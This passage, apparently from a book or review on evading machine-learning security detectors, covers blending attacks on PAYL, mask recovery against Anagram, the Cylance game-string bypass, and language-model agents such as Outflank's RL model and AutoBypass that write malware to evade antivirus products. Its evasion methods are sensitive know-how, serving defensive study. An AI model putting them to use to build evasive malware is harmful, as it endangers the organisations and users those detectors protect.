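Suppose a service uses only three symbols, A, B and C. They make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a normal packet on average, with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 5 percentage points. A packet with 55% A, 25% B and 20% C is at a distance of 0.05/0.10 + 0.05/0.05 + 0/0.05 = 1.5, ignoring α. An attack with 20% A, 20% B and 60% C is at a distance of 3 + 2 + 8 = 13. Wang and Stolfo pointed out that a threshold of 256 would let each of the 256 byte values differ from its average by one standard deviation. The equivalent threshold for three symbols is 3, so only the attack triggers an alert.

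In simulated traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recorded in 1999 for comparing detectors, PAYL caught 57 of the 97 attacks it could have detected, with a false positive rate below 1% on every port. On the web port, it caught nearly all the attacks with a false positive rate of about 0.1%. It did worse on email and remote logins, where people can type anything. On real traffic to Columbia's computer science web server, a profile built from August traffic flagged 1.3% of September's packets, or 13,000 per million, because applicants had started to upload PDF files.

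Wang and Stolfo also claimed that PAYL would resist mimicry, in which an attacker makes an attack look like normal traffic. Attackers would not know what was normal at a particular site, and would have to watch its traffic "for a long period of time" to find out.

### Blending an attack into normal traffic

Kolesnikov's *Advanced Polymorphic Worms* first proposed worms that blend in with normal traffic. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) developed the idea into a full attack on PAYL. A polymorphic attack changes its bytes with every copy, so no fixed signature matches it. Earlier tools made copies that differed from one another but did not resemble normal traffic, so PAYL still caught them. A blending attack also matches the normal byte frequencies, which an attacker could learn from a few dozen packets.

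In the three-symbol example, suppose the attack consists of 10 As, 10 Bs and 30 Cs. The attacker replaces every C with an A, every A with a B and every B with a C, so that the most common symbol in the attack becomes the most common one in normal traffic. The packet now has 30 As, 10 Bs and 10 Cs, and its distance drops from 13 to 3. Adding 8 Bs and 2 Cs as padding gives exactly 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, which reduces the distance to zero.

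Fogla and colleagues proved that this is the least padding that gives a perfect match. They compared each symbol's share of the re-encoded attack with its share of normal traffic. If the most overused symbol is δ times too frequent, the finished packet must be δ times as long as the re-encoded attack. Here A makes up 60% instead of 50%, so δ is 1.2 and 50 symbols become 60. The packet must also carry a small program that reverses the substitution. The attacker can't encode this program and must account for its bytes when choosing the substitution and padding.

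The attack assumes that the attacker knows which kind of detector the target uses and already controls a computer that exchanges traffic with it. The attacker can then build a profile the way PAYL does. Fogla and colleagues gave PAYL 14 days of web traffic from their department at Georgia Tech, and gave the attacker a fifteenth day. The attacker's profile stabilized after 8 to 14 packets of a given length. A version of PAYL that counts pairs of adjacent bytes took 18 to 40 packets to imitate.

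The test used an attack on Microsoft's media server software. PAYL had caught every copy that an earlier polymorphic tool produced, but blended copies got past both the single-byte and byte-pair versions. Lowering the threshold only forced the attacker to spread the attack over more packets, which left more room for padding in each. With 730-byte packets, the attacker needed two packets when single-byte PAYL flagged 0.01% of normal traffic, and five when it flagged 10%. Those three extra packets would have meant almost 100,000 more false alarms per million normal packets. Counting pairs of bytes hardly helped, because normal pair frequencies vary so much that the threshold had to be very high.

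Hiding PAYL's scores would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker never asked for them and needed only the published method and the target's ordinary traffic. The defender's only option was to add something that neither revealed. Fogla and colleagues suggested counting pairs of bytes a certain distance apart and choosing that distance at random. This secret is small, because if the distance can be anything from 1 to 20, an attacker who guesses is right one time in 20. Using three different distances at once gives 1,140 combinations but takes three times as much computation. Fogla and colleagues reported promising results, but only preliminary ones.

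### Anagram's longer sequences and secret mask

The Columbia group's second detector made mimicry harder in two ways. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo (2006), in *Anagram*, replaced single bytes with longer sequences, called n-grams, where n is the number of bytes. With n = 5, the word "normal" contains two of them, "norma" and "ormal". There are about a trillion possible 5-grams and only a thousand or so in a packet, so no realistic amount of training traffic can show how frequent each one is. Anagram therefore records only whether a sequence has ever occurred. It stores the answers in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never forgets an entry but occasionally mistakes a new sequence for an old one. The basic score is the share of a packet's sequences that are new:

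score = N_new / T,

where T is the total number of sequences in the packet. A 104-byte packet contains 100 5-grams. One foreign byte in the middle of normal text can make five of them new, for a score of 5%. New sequences that also occur in known attacks or viruses count five times as much.

After 90 hours of training on Columbia's traffic, Anagram with 5-grams caught every attack in the test at a false positive rate of about 0.006%. A version that counted frequencies had 14 times as many false positives. On one of the department's two web servers, a rate of 0.01% meant about one false alert an hour, few enough for a person to check. The detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the test contained only about half a dozen kinds of attack and Wang and colleagues set the threshold to catch them all.

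They then adapted the blending attack to Anagram by padding the attack packets with long addresses from the target website. Anagram still caught every variant, because at least 15% to 20% of each packet had to be code, and that code produced new sequences. The false positive rate rose to about 0.1% in the worst case. But an attacker who spread the code more thinly could lower the score further.

The second change was meant to prevent this. Each copy of Anagram chooses a random pattern, called a mask, that divides every packet into two groups of bytes. The detector joins the bytes in each group, scores the groups separately and gives the packet the higher score. Suppose a padded packet contains 200 sequences, 20 of them new, so its overall score is 10%. If 18 of the new ones fall into a group of 100, the packet scores 18%. To lower that score, the attacker has to add padding to that group,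 but doesn't know which bytes belong to it.

Choosing every byte's group independently would break up most of the sequences, so each stretch of the mask has to be at least ten bytes long. With this rule, randomised testing had about the same average false positive rate as ordinary testing, but the rate varied more from one mask to another.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could still send one instruction per packet and fill the rest with normal data. To catch that, Anagram would have to flag packets with almost any new sequence, or 10% to 25% of all traffic. They suggested passing the flagged requests to a closely monitored copy of the server instead of blocking them, so that false alarms would slow responses instead of taking up an analyst's attention. If the monitored server takes 20% longer, sending it a tenth of the requests adds 2% to the average response time. But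 one monitoring tool they mention has an overhead of 200%, so diverting a quarter of the requests to a server running it would add 50%.

### Recovering the mask

The mask is a fixed secret, and every answer the detector gives depends on it. In the doctoral thesis *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks* (Carlos III University of Madrid, 2014), Pastrana Portillo showed that an attacker can work out the mask from answers of "normal" or "anomalous" alone.

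Like Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters, the method starts from an input very close to the threshold. The attacker finds a packet that Anagram only just accepts, then makes the same small change at one position after another. The change usually causes an alert only if it falls in the group with the highest score, so the attacker can tell which positions belong to that group. The attacker then repeats this for the other groups. Some positions give misleading results, because changing a sequence that already counts as new doesn't raise the score. Pastrana Portillo therefore used several borderline packets and took a majority vote.

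With 40 such packets, the attack recovered masks with two groups, the kind Wang and colleagues had tested, without errors. For masks with three to seven groups, the average error was 8% or less. A run took between 40 seconds and two minutes.

The number of probes is less clear. The thesis gives averages of 100 to 6,000, depending on the number of groups, but these look too low for the whole attack. Checking 128 positions with each of 40 packets takes 5,120 probes for one group, not counting the search for the borderline packets. The averages may be per borderline packet. The scale on the thesis's chart of queries extends to 400,000, which also suggests complex masks took tens of thousands of probes or more.

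In principle, an attacker could find the secret with far fewer queries. By a simple count, there are about 690 million ways to divide 128 bytes between two groups in stretches of at least ten. That is too many to guess, but it amounts to only about 29 bits, so by Kaneko and Baldwin's limit some 30 perfectly chosen yes-or-no answers could be enough. A longer mask or more groups would make the secret larger, but Pastrana Portillo found that the false positive rate rose with the number of groups.

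Pastrana Portillo described two situations in which an attacker could learn which probes set off alerts. In the first, an outside auditor briefly controls a trained detector and runs the probes among other tests. In the second, the detector is in use, and an employee or a compromised device inside the network reports which packets set off alerts. Differences in response time might also reveal whether a packet set off an alert. Pastrana Portillo did not claim that either situation is practical. An attack on a live detector would set off many alerts, although the attacker could spread the probes over a longer period.

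Besides putting the padding in the right place, an attacker who knows the mask can hide code where the detector joins separate pieces of a packet. Joining pieces creates new sequences even in harmless traffic, so a randomised detector needs a higher threshold and therefore tolerates new sequences at the joins. The mask also cuts up any sequence that would match a known attack. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014), a journal article on the same attack, calls this form of randomisation a "double-edged sword".

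The thesis illustrates this with a small web attack. A version arranged to fit the mask scored 0.38, well below the randomised detector's threshold of 0.55, while the same packet scored 0.60 without randomisation. But a version with ordinary padding, which made no use of the mask, scored 0.53 and would also have evaded detection. The example is therefore better evidence that the higher threshold is harmful than that the attacker needed to know the mask.

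### Changing the secret or withholding the answers

Pastrana Portillo proposes choosing a new mask for every packet, so that the detector's answers about one packet would not help an attacker predict how it will treat the next. Pastrana Portillo says this would stop the attack, but did not measure its effect on detection or false alarms.

Because the mask changes each time, an attacker may also get a detected packet through by sending it again. A packet that gets through under one mask in 20 will take 20 attempts on average, provided that nobody reacts to the 19 alerts. Retrying works less well for attacks that need many packets. If each packet gets through under half of all masks, a ten-packet attack goes undetected about once in a thousand attempts.

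The defender could instead change the mask at intervals, for example after every thousand alerts. Many of the attacker's probes set off alerts, so probing would make the next change come sooner. The attack in the thesis would probably not finish within a thousand alerts, but a method closer to the theoretical minimum of 30 answers would. Anagram can change its mask often without retraining, because it applies the mask only when it tests a packet and the stored sequences stay the same. Wang and colleagues also tried training separate models of PAYL on secret portions of the traffic. This stopped mimicry too, but it used substantially more computing power, and changing the portions would mean training new models.

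A detector that only alerts staff can hide its classifications from attackers more easily than one that blocks traffic, because a sender whose connection is blocked learns the label, though not the score. Wang and colleagues suggested sending suspicious requests to a monitored server, which would help because the sender still gets a normal reply. That reply would have to take about as long as one from the ordinary server, or the delay would reveal the classification.

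Other detectors had similar difficulties with fixed secrets. KIDS, a detector from 2010, used a secret key to decide how to extract features from a request. According to Pastrana Portillo, other researchers broke that secrecy in 2013. An encryption key can stay secret even after an attacker observes an enormous number of messages, because designers choose mathematics that makes each message useless for finding the key. A detector's designers have less freedom because it must treat similar harmless packets alike under every key to avoid more false alarms, and this regularity helps attackers learn from its answers.

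### Attacks that need no answers

Pearce and Landers built their surrogate model from Proofpoint's leaked scores, but an attacker can also build one from data similar to the defender's training data. In another experiment in the thesis, Pastrana Portillo trained simple models on web requests resembling those used to train four standard classifiers, without querying the classifiers. These models relied heavily on how often certain characters occurred. In one example, changing a single letter to upper case throughout an attack got it past all four classifiers, and the web server ignored the change. Converting all requests to the same case before classifying them would have prevented this evasion.

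The same method worked less well on detectors that examine connection statistics instead of packet contents. For one dataset, the surrogate identified the number of bytes the victim sends back as the feature to alter, but the attacker does not control that number. Studies that alter only the recorded statistics can therefore overstate the danger, because the altered values may not occur in any real connection.

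In the largest recent comparison, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) used eight methods to alter records of malicious connections until one neural network labelled them benign, then tested the altered records on other models. The study covered fifteen detection models and twenty types of attack, and on average 41% of the altered records evaded detection. Models trained on similar data tend to separate malicious from benign traffic in similar ways, so an input that fools one has a fair chance of fooling another. Keeping the choice of model secret therefore gives only partial protection.

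Changing the training helped more. Alatawi combined several models and trained them on altered records as well as ordinary ones, which reduced the attacks' average success rate to 3%. This defence uses the attack methods in training rather than hiding information from the attacker. The 3% figure is for records made to fool a single neural network, and an attacker could instead train a surrogate of the combined model. Alatawi also notes that the benefits of such training can depend on which attacks it included.

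Another approach exploits the way detectors group packets by time, and needs neither answers nor a surrogate. Many detectors of industrial traffic divide it into time windows and calculate statistics for each, such as the number of packets. For example, a detector might flag any ten-second window with more than 50 packets from one device. Suppose an attacker sends 60 packets in one window, 15 of them in the last half-second. Delaying those 15 by half a second leaves 45 packets in the first window and puts 15 in the next, so the detector flags neither window, though the attack is otherwise unchanged.

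Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) tested a subtler version of this in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, using three kinds of learned classifier and two sets of industrial traffic. Their attacker moves packets across the nearest window boundary, but never by more than the connection's usual variation in timing. The attacker needs no examples of the network's benign traffic but must control when the malicious packets are sent, which anyone with a compromised device on the network can do. Detection fell for attacks with enough packets to redistribute and hardly changed for the others.

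A comparison attack that queried the classifier many times per window succeeded more often than the timing attack. Hiding the classifier's answers would have stopped the comparison attack but not affected the timing attack. The timing attack depends on a reasonable guess at the length and starting point of the windows, which is not difficult because common tools offer only a few default lengths. A defender could choose an unusual length and vary the starting point, but the statistics depend on both, so the classifier would need retraining and a new check of its false alarms.

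## Antivirus classifiers that attackers can test in private

An antivirus product runs on its customer's computer, so a malware author can install a copy, disconnect the computer from the internet and scan as many files as they like. The vendor can't cap these scans, delay the answers or look for a suspicious pattern, because it never learns that the scans happened. In the formula for the length of an attack, T = N / (m · r), the number of probes per day depends only on the attacker's hardware. If each scan takes a second, 10,000 probes take less than three hours, compared with 100 days under a limit of 100 a day.

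### Testing as a paid service

Few attackers want to buy and maintain two dozen antivirus products, which helps to explain the underground testing services that Bursztein described in 2018. For a fee, these services test malware against many products and keep it secret. Public scanning sites such as VirusTotal also test files against many products, but they share those files with the antivirus industry.

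Scan4you, one of the largest counter antivirus services, ran from at least 2009 until 2016 and had thousands of users. It promised not to share uploaded files with antivirus companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's September 2018 press release, *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from shops, at a cost of $292 million to one retailer. The developer of Citadel, malware that infected over 11 million computers, built Scan4you's checks into the Citadel toolkit.

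Testing against many products at once also turns yes-or-no answers into something like a score. Recorded Future's *Malware Crypting Services and the Threat Actors Who Sell Them* describes a seller who disguises other people's malware. The seller claims to have cut the number of products flagging a sample from 18 of 25 to 0 on one testing site, and from 11 of 21 to 1 on another. These figures are advertising, but they show what a customer sees. If a change lowers the count from 18 to 15, the attacker knows it helped, even though each product returned only "malicious" or "benign". A count out of 25 has 26 possible values, so it carries up to 4.7 bits, and the list of which products flagged the sample can carry more.

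Police seized four of these sites on 27 May 2025, after investigators made undercover purchases and found links to ransomware groups, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* lists AVCheck, the source of the seller's 18-out-of-25 figure, as one of the four.

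Recorded Future studied 24 sellers who had been active in disguising malware within the past year, and found that they still compete on scan results and can still get them from private sites. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) reports that disguising a single file costs US$25 or more, often with a scan report included as proof. Most sellers offer customer support, and often promise to disguise a file again once antivirus products detect it. One seller in Recorded Future's study does so every ten minutes, whether or not the file has been detected. A signature (a fixed pattern copied from known malware) that describes only one disguised copy may therefore match nothing by the time it reaches antivirus customers.

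### The game on Cylance's whitelist

Learned classifiers were expected to stop attackers from evading detection by mutating malware, because they judge a file by its general features and can recognise variants that match no signature. Cylance, owned by BlackBerry, sold an antivirus product called PROTECT that relied on a neural network and handled simple mutations well. The Australian security firm Skylight Cyber changed one byte of a well-known hacking tool (*Cylance, I Kill You!*, 2019). By its estimate, this was enough to get the tool past more than half of all endpoint protection products, but Cylance's classifier still flagged it.

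The researchers, named in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* as Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, then studied their installed copy to see how it classified files. With detailed logging on, the product recorded a score for each file, from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign). The altered hacking tool scored −852.

Removing the scores from the log would have achieved little, because the researchers could run the product's scoring component themselves on any file. Cylance had encrypted the model, but software that uses a model on a customer's computer must be able to decrypt it there, so anyone who controls the computer can use the model to score files.

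The classifier converted each program into 7,000 features, some of which depended on which pieces of text the program contained, and combined them into a score. A separate mechanism then compared the program with a few dozen families of known programs and could overrule the score if the program was very close to one of them. This mechanism was in effect a whitelist, and one of its entries was named after a popular online game.

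The researchers assumed that Cylance had added the list to correct the main model's mistakes. An antivirus vendor has good reason to do that, because a single mistake can affect many customers. If a product on a million computers wrongly flags a game that 2% of its users play, it produces 20,000 false alarms on the same day. Retraining a neural network to fix the mistake takes time and may cause new ones, whereas an exception works immediately.

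The exception was hard to abuse, since a malicious program would have had to resemble the game in thousands of ways. But the researchers suspected that if Cylance had later retrained the main model to classify the game correctly, the model might have learned to treat the game's text as strong evidence that a file was benign. This rule would have worked very well on the training examples, because no malware author had any reason to include text from a game. But text is one of the easiest things to add to a program without changing what the program does. When the researchers added text from the game to the hacking tool, its score rose from −852 to 999.

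Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter had the same weakness, because it relied heavily on a few favourable words. Relying on evidence that a file is harmless is especially risky for a classifier, because malware authors can't easily remove the parts that do the damage but can add as much innocent material as they like.

Skylight Cyber inferred the role of the whitelist, since it never saw how Cylance trained its model. In September 2019 Skylight added that text from many other games worked just as well, so either several games had received special treatment or the bias was broader than a single exception. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws, also mentions Cylance's unusual design choices for whitelisting. But it treats the reliance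 on specific details as a common weakness of machine learning, which another vendor's product could have without any whitelist.

### Success rates from 50% to 100%

Skylight Cyber first tried the method on a published list of the ten most common kinds of malware in May 2019, and it worked on all ten. In a larger test, 88.54% of 384 malicious files passed as benign, which the firm rounded to "close to 90%". For the same test, SecurityWeek reported a lower figure of over 83%, and Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, reported 84%. Skylight Cyber reached 88.54% only after adding the text several times to each file, so the lower figures may describe its earlier attempts.

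The CERT Coordination Center repeated a success rate of about 85% that it had not measured itself. It also quoted Cylance's internal tests, in which the method worked 50% of the time. Outsiders can't explain the gap without knowing which files Cylance tested.

For an attacker with an installed copy, the gap makes less difference than it seems. At a 50% success rate, an attacker with ten malicious programs would expect five to pass, and would test all ten before sending only those that did. The CERT Coordination Center similarly concluded that finding a working bypass would take little effort at either rate.

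Skylight Cyber published on 18 July 2019 without warning Cylance first, which Loeb called irresponsible. Cylance sent out a fix three days later. The company played down the problem, saying that it arose only in limited circumstances, and described three changes:

- It added checks to the part of the product that reads files, to detect manipulated features and stop them from affecting the score.
- It strengthened the model to notice when certain features carried a disproportionate share of the weight.
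- It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

All three could increase false alarms. Some legitimate programs contain large amounts of repeated text and might look manipulated. The removed features had presumably helped the model recognise benign software, since training had given them so much weight. The published descriptions of the fix give no false positive rates from before or after it, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it increased false alarms. According to Skylight Cyber, the method still worked on Cylance's home edition in September. Cylance had told the firm that the enterprise edition was secure, but the firm could not check this.

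The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the specific text that Skylight Cyber had used and to make similar attacks harder to find, but doubted that this would be enough. It predicted that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering" and that Skylight Cyber's way of finding weak features would probably work on other vendors' products. It based this on how easily researchers had fooled neural networks that recognise faces or road scenes. However, an attacker can alter an image much more freely than a program, which has to keep working. The center acknowledged in its advisory that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files limits attackers in the same way.

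### Alerts as training rewards

Ashkenazy and Zini had to read a product's code to find its weakness. Other researchers have since automated the search by having a language model write many programs and learn from how an installed product reacts.

Outflank, a company that sells attack tools to red teams, presented such a system in *Training Specialist Models* in August 2025. The system's target was Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a product that monitors companies' computers. Outflank trained a small open model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and shifts towards whatever earns a higher reward. A working program earned a fixed reward for evasion, minus a deduction for each alert it set off, with larger deductions for more severe alerts.

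Defender's alerts thus served as scores. If only one attempt in a thousand avoided every alert, a reward only for complete success would teach the model nothing from the other 999. With graded rewards, it can learn that an attempt with two minor alerts was better than one with five serious ones. Outflank didn't report a comparison with all-or-nothing rewards, so the results don't show how much the severity levels helped.

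After training, over 8% of the model's outputs raised no alert. Each output costs a fraction of a cent, so an attacker can afford many attempts. If attempts succeed independently, eight of them produce at least one success about half the time, and Outflank found that eight attempts per task were much more reliable than one. The reward was still rising when the company stopped training to save money, so a longer run might have done better.

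The training needed a modest number of verdicts from Defender. It used 455 tasks with seven attempts at each, or 3,185 programs if the model went through the tasks once, and Defender judged only the programs that worked. By comparison, Lowd and Meek's quicker attacks on spam filters needed 3,000 to 4,000 probes. Training the model also takes less expertise than Ashkenazy and Zini had. Outflank wrote no examples of evasive programs, and concluded that people could train such a model without knowing how to evade the product themselves.

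Outflank has a commercial interest in such results, and its model did much worse when other researchers tested it. In the study by Yuan, Chen and colleagues described below, only 14 of the model's 300 attempts produced a program, and only one of those got past Windows Defender, the antivirus product built into Windows. The researchers may have given the model instructions unlike those it had been trained on.

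Microsoft's customers use severity levels to decide which alerts to look at first, and a security team with thousands of alerts a day can hardly work without some such ranking. Microsoft could in principle stop showing the levels, but these customers would lose them too, because an attacker who buys Defender receives the same information as every other customer. Proofpoint could remove its scores from bounce messages because the people who received the messages didn't need the scores.

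### AutoBypass and the value of feedback

*Mutate to Bypass* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes a more elaborate system called AutoBypass, a group of language-model agents that plan a malicious program, write it, run it on a computer with a security product installed, and revise it if the product reacts. The agents can draw on a collection of published material about evasion and detection. The researchers tested seven commercial products using three kinds of malicious program, with 30 runs for each combination. A run counted as a success if any version, within a limit of five revisions, ran and contacted its controller without an alert.

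The highest success rate was 90%, against Windows Defender. It can't be compared with Outflank's 8%, which was for single outputs against a different Microsoft product. The rates also varied widely between products, as these averages over the three programs show:

| Product | Runs that evaded it | Still evading a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Defender | 88% | 77% |
| Trend Micro | 86% | 73% |
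| McAfee | 84% | 83% |
| Kaspersky | 56% | 41% |
| Bitdefender | 50% | 38% |
| Avira | 43% | 39% |
| Elastic | 20% | 19% |

Bitdefender's average covers a range from 13% for a widely known program to 77% for a less familiar one. Elastic had the best results even though it publishes its behavioural rules and many of its signatures. AutoBypass's collection included more than 700 of these rules. Elastic keeps another part of its product secret, but Yuan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of evading Elastic to its aggressive monitoring of running programs. Such monitoring may also flag more legitimate software, but the study didn't measure false positives.

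The products' alerts seldom explained what had triggered them, so AutoBypass watched the computer and inferred a likely cause from when and how the product intervened. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee these inferences were right. Still, even if a vendor made its alerts vaguer, an attacker would see that a file had disappeared or a program had stopped, because the attacker owns the machine.

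Yuan and colleagues came closest to testing how much this feedback helped when they switched off AutoBypass's record of earlier attempts, which included the inferred causes of failure. They did not run the system without the feedback itself. With two small models against two products, Windows Defender and Kaspersky, total successes fell from 75 to 71 out of 120. The largest drop for any combination of model and product was from 13 to 10 out of 30, which could easily be chance.

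This suggests that remembering past failures helped little, but it doesn't show that feedback was worthless. The agents still tested each program on the real product, and each run still ended at the first version that got through, which is the most basic way to use feedback. Measuring the value of this selection would have required comparing the selected versions with versions that the agents had never tested.

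Another part of the same experiment removed the collection of published material along with the record. Successes then fell to 45 out of 120, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the collection was the decisive factor. However, the material seems mainly to have helped small models write programs that ran. Without it, the number of working programs fell from 109 to 60, but the share of them that evaded detection was 75%, compared with 69% with the collection. Almost every working program got past Windows Defender whatever information the agents had, so hiding answers could hardly have made a difference. Feedback should matter more against products that stop most attempts, such as Elastic's, but the experiment didn't include them.

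After a month, 333 of the 384 successful programs still evaded detection, so the products had begun to detect about one in seven. Part of the improvement came from the vendors' own servers, to which installed products send suspicious files for analysis. Part came from VirusTotal, where the researchers had uploaded their programs. They confirmed by hand that products began detecting uploaded programs much sooner than those that had not been uploaded. Attackers can avoid this by using private testing services, so their malware would probably evade detection for longer than these figures suggest.

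### A hundred variants and one signature

If a vendor needs weeks to detect a malicious program, an attacker would like to have a new version ready by then. *The Infinite Mutation Engine* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, May 2026) measured what it costs to produce new versions and how much they differ. Language models can also write variants of web attacks, but this study dealt with complete malicious programs that find files, encrypt them and send them out.

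The researchers had one commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, write the same program 200 times. They specified only what the program should do for the first 100 versions, then also told the model to make each of the other 100 different from the earlier ones. A program counted only if it worked. The plain versions cost $0.41 each and the varied ones $0.73, or $0.44 and $1.16 without a discount for repeated text in the prompts. At the discounted rate, a hundred varied programs cost $73, about what the cheapest underground sellers charge to disguise three files, although those sellers usually also test the files against antivirus products.

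Analysts often use clustering, which groups similar files automatically, to recognise that a new file belongs to a known malware family. Each program in the study had four parts, and the researchers clustered each part separately by the structure of its code. For three of the parts, 88% to 93% of the varied versions fitted into no group, so an analyst relying on this method would have seen about ninety unrelated programs.

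The researchers also used a model that represents what code does more than how it is laid out. For three of the four parts, it placed all 100 variants in a single group. Hortea and colleagues count this as another success for the attacker, because the model could no longer distinguish the variants. But the grouping might help a defender who wants to recognise every variant as the same malware, provided innocent programs don't fall into the same group. The study didn't compare the variants with any innocent programs.

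Simple signatures did far better than structural clustering. The researchers looked for short sequences of code that all the variants shared, and found that a single signature matched every one. This worked because the instructions to the model fixed the names and inputs that connected the program's four parts. The model wrote the parts separately, and the fourth had to load and call the other three. It changed almost everything inside the parts but kept these connections, which the program needed to work.

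Hortea and colleagues point out that a program written in one piece would not need these fixed connections, which would leave the signature nothing to match. Even with separate parts, an attacker could choose new names for each version. The result shows that versions which look very different by one measure can still share an obvious constant, and that defenders should look for such constants before giving up on signatures. It doesn't show that signatures will catch model-written malware in general.

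The study was also limited to 200 programs from one model in one programming language, and the researchers examined the code without testing it against any antivirus product. Real products also watch what a program does, and all 200 did the same things, so they may be easier to detect than their code alone suggests. But the researchers chose their signature after seeing all the variants, and they reported no false positive rate for it. A vendor usually starts with one sample and has to guess which parts will stay the same, which may make detection harder.

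Private testing also shortens the time a good signature stays useful. Once the vendor has sent it to customers, an attacker who has the antivirus installed will see it detect every variant at once. This strongly suggests that the variants share something, and replacing them costs only $0.73 each.

### Layers that the attacker has not installed

After the Cylance case, the CERT Coordination Center advised companies not to depend on any single classifier. It said a network monitor, web proxy or email server should also check the files that a computer downloads. It also advised vendors to keep signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning, and to test their own products with the public toolkits that researchers use to fool classifiers. Vendors had promised that a learned model could run for years with few updates and little computing power. Skylight Cyber also recommended a mixture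 of methods, but noted that a product loses both advantages if it needs signatures and rules too.

Extra layers help most when the attacker can't test against them. Suppose an attacker knows that a file will pass a company's antivirus product but has no copy of its email gateway. If the gateway flags 60% of malware, the file has a 40% chance of getting through instead of being nearly certain to. The true chance is probably higher, because a variant that fools one classifier often fools others, as Alatawi found with network detectors. Adding a second antivirus brand helps less, since an underground service will already have tested the file against that brand. Yuan and colleagues ran all seven products with their default settings. A company that has changed its settings is harder to test against, because the attacker's copy doesn't have those changes.

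Stricter settings and extra layers add false alarms. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends setting signature and heuristic detection (which looks for suspicious patterns) to high sensitivity, but doesn't estimate how many legitimate files this would flag. It also advises defenders to watch what programs do in memory, because disguised malware has to unpack itself before it can act.

Vendors can also move part of the classifier to their own servers, where they can again limit probing. An attacker who tests while connected to the internet then risks showing each new variant to the vendor. Testing offline avoids this, but the attacker doesn't learn whether the variant would pass the server's checks. Honest customers' files may leave their computers, however, and their protection is weaker when they are offline. The defence is also incomplete. According to Recorded Future, the seller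 who re-disguises files every ten minutes also claims to get past the online checks in Windows Defender, though it cautions that such claims are unverified.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's list begins with application control, which doesn't depend on a classifier. Under application control, a computer runs only programs that the organisation has approved. A new variant is not on the approved list, however benign it looks, so private scans don't help an attacker run it, although the attacker may still find a way to misuse an approved program. Staff have to approve every legitimate program while their colleagues wait, so some organisations prefer to hold unfamiliar files for a limited time.

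## Web application firewalls and rewritten SQL injections

A company can restrict its own computers to approved programs, but a public website has to accept whatever its visitors type. Many sites therefore use a web application firewall, which inspects each request before it reaches the site and blocks any that look like attacks.

One such attack is SQL injection. SQL is the language many websites use to query their databases. When a visitor fills in a search box or a login form, a badly written site pastes the text into a database command. An attacker can type text that changes the command so that it returns every customer's record instead of one. The lasting fix is to change the site's code so it never treats a visitor's text as part of a command. The firewall protects sites whose owners have not done this everywhere.

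The firewall has to judge the text of a request, while the harm depends on what the database does with it, and the same command can be written in many ways. These two harmless queries find the same book:

- `SELECT title FROM books WHERE id = 16`
- `select title from books where id = 0x10 and 2 < 3`

SQL keywords are not case-sensitive, 0x10 is 16 written in base 16, and the added condition is always true. Spacing and comments can vary too. A command with ten places that each allow four equivalent forms has over a million versions.

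### Following the score

Demetrio and Costa (2020), in *WAF-A-MoLE*, automated the search for a version that a learned classifier misses. Their program starts with one SQL injection that the classifier detects, and repeats four steps:

1. Take the variant with the lowest score from a pool, which at first holds only the original.
2. Make new variants of it using seven kinds of change that are meant to preserve its meaning, such as altering capitals, spacing, comments or the way a number is written.
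3. Submit the new variants to the classifier and read their scores.
4. Add a new variant to the pool if it scored lower than the one it came from, and otherwise discard it.

Suppose the original scores 100% and three variants score 100%, 96% and 91%. The program keeps the last two and continues from the 91% variant. If changing that one further doesn't help, it can go back to the 96% variant. It stops when a score falls to the threshold, for instance 50%. If the classifier returned only labels, the program couldn't tell the three variants apart.

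Demetrio and Costa tested nine classifiers. One was WAF-Brain, a published neural network that reads a query a few characters at a time. Four others counted the kinds of symbols in the query, and the remaining four were versions of SQLiGoT, which also records which symbols occur near each other. All nine rated the original as certain to be an attack, and the program got a variant past each of them. Some scores fell within milliseconds, but the classifiers ran on the researchers' own machine, where answers arrive much faster than over the internet.

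The researchers also applied the same changes at random, without using the scores, 100 times for each classifier, and compared the best result with a single guided run. SQLiGoT withstood all the random runs because most changes left the query in a region where the classifier's confidence stayed high. The guided run still evaded SQLiGoT, though with more effort than it needed against the other classifiers. Using the scores was therefore more effective against SQLiGoT than making 100 times as many runs, at least for the one attack the researchers started from.

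Despite its resistance, SQLiGoT might have been hard to use in practice, because the paper's accuracy figures imply that its four versions flagged about 5% to 16% of benign queries as attacks. One of the symbol-counting classifiers flagged 98% of benign queries, and the program still found an attack that the classifier allowed.

### Firewalls that answer only "allowed" or "blocked"

A commercial firewall doesn't normally show visitors its scores. In *AdvSQLi*, Qu, Ling and colleagues (2024) attacked seven firewalls under this restriction. They set up each one in front of their own test website, and their program could detect only whether a request had been allowed or blocked.

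AdvSQLi also rewrites queries more carefully than WAF-A-MoLE, which replaces text wherever it finds a match and can break a command by, for example, changing the "or" inside "order". AdvSQLi first divides the query into its grammatical parts and replaces each part only with an equivalent one. When Qu and colleagues ran the variants on real databases, all of AdvSQLi's worked, but half of WAF-A-MoLE's had stopped working after four rounds of changes. Some of the variants that evaded classifiers in 2020 may therefore have been harmless.

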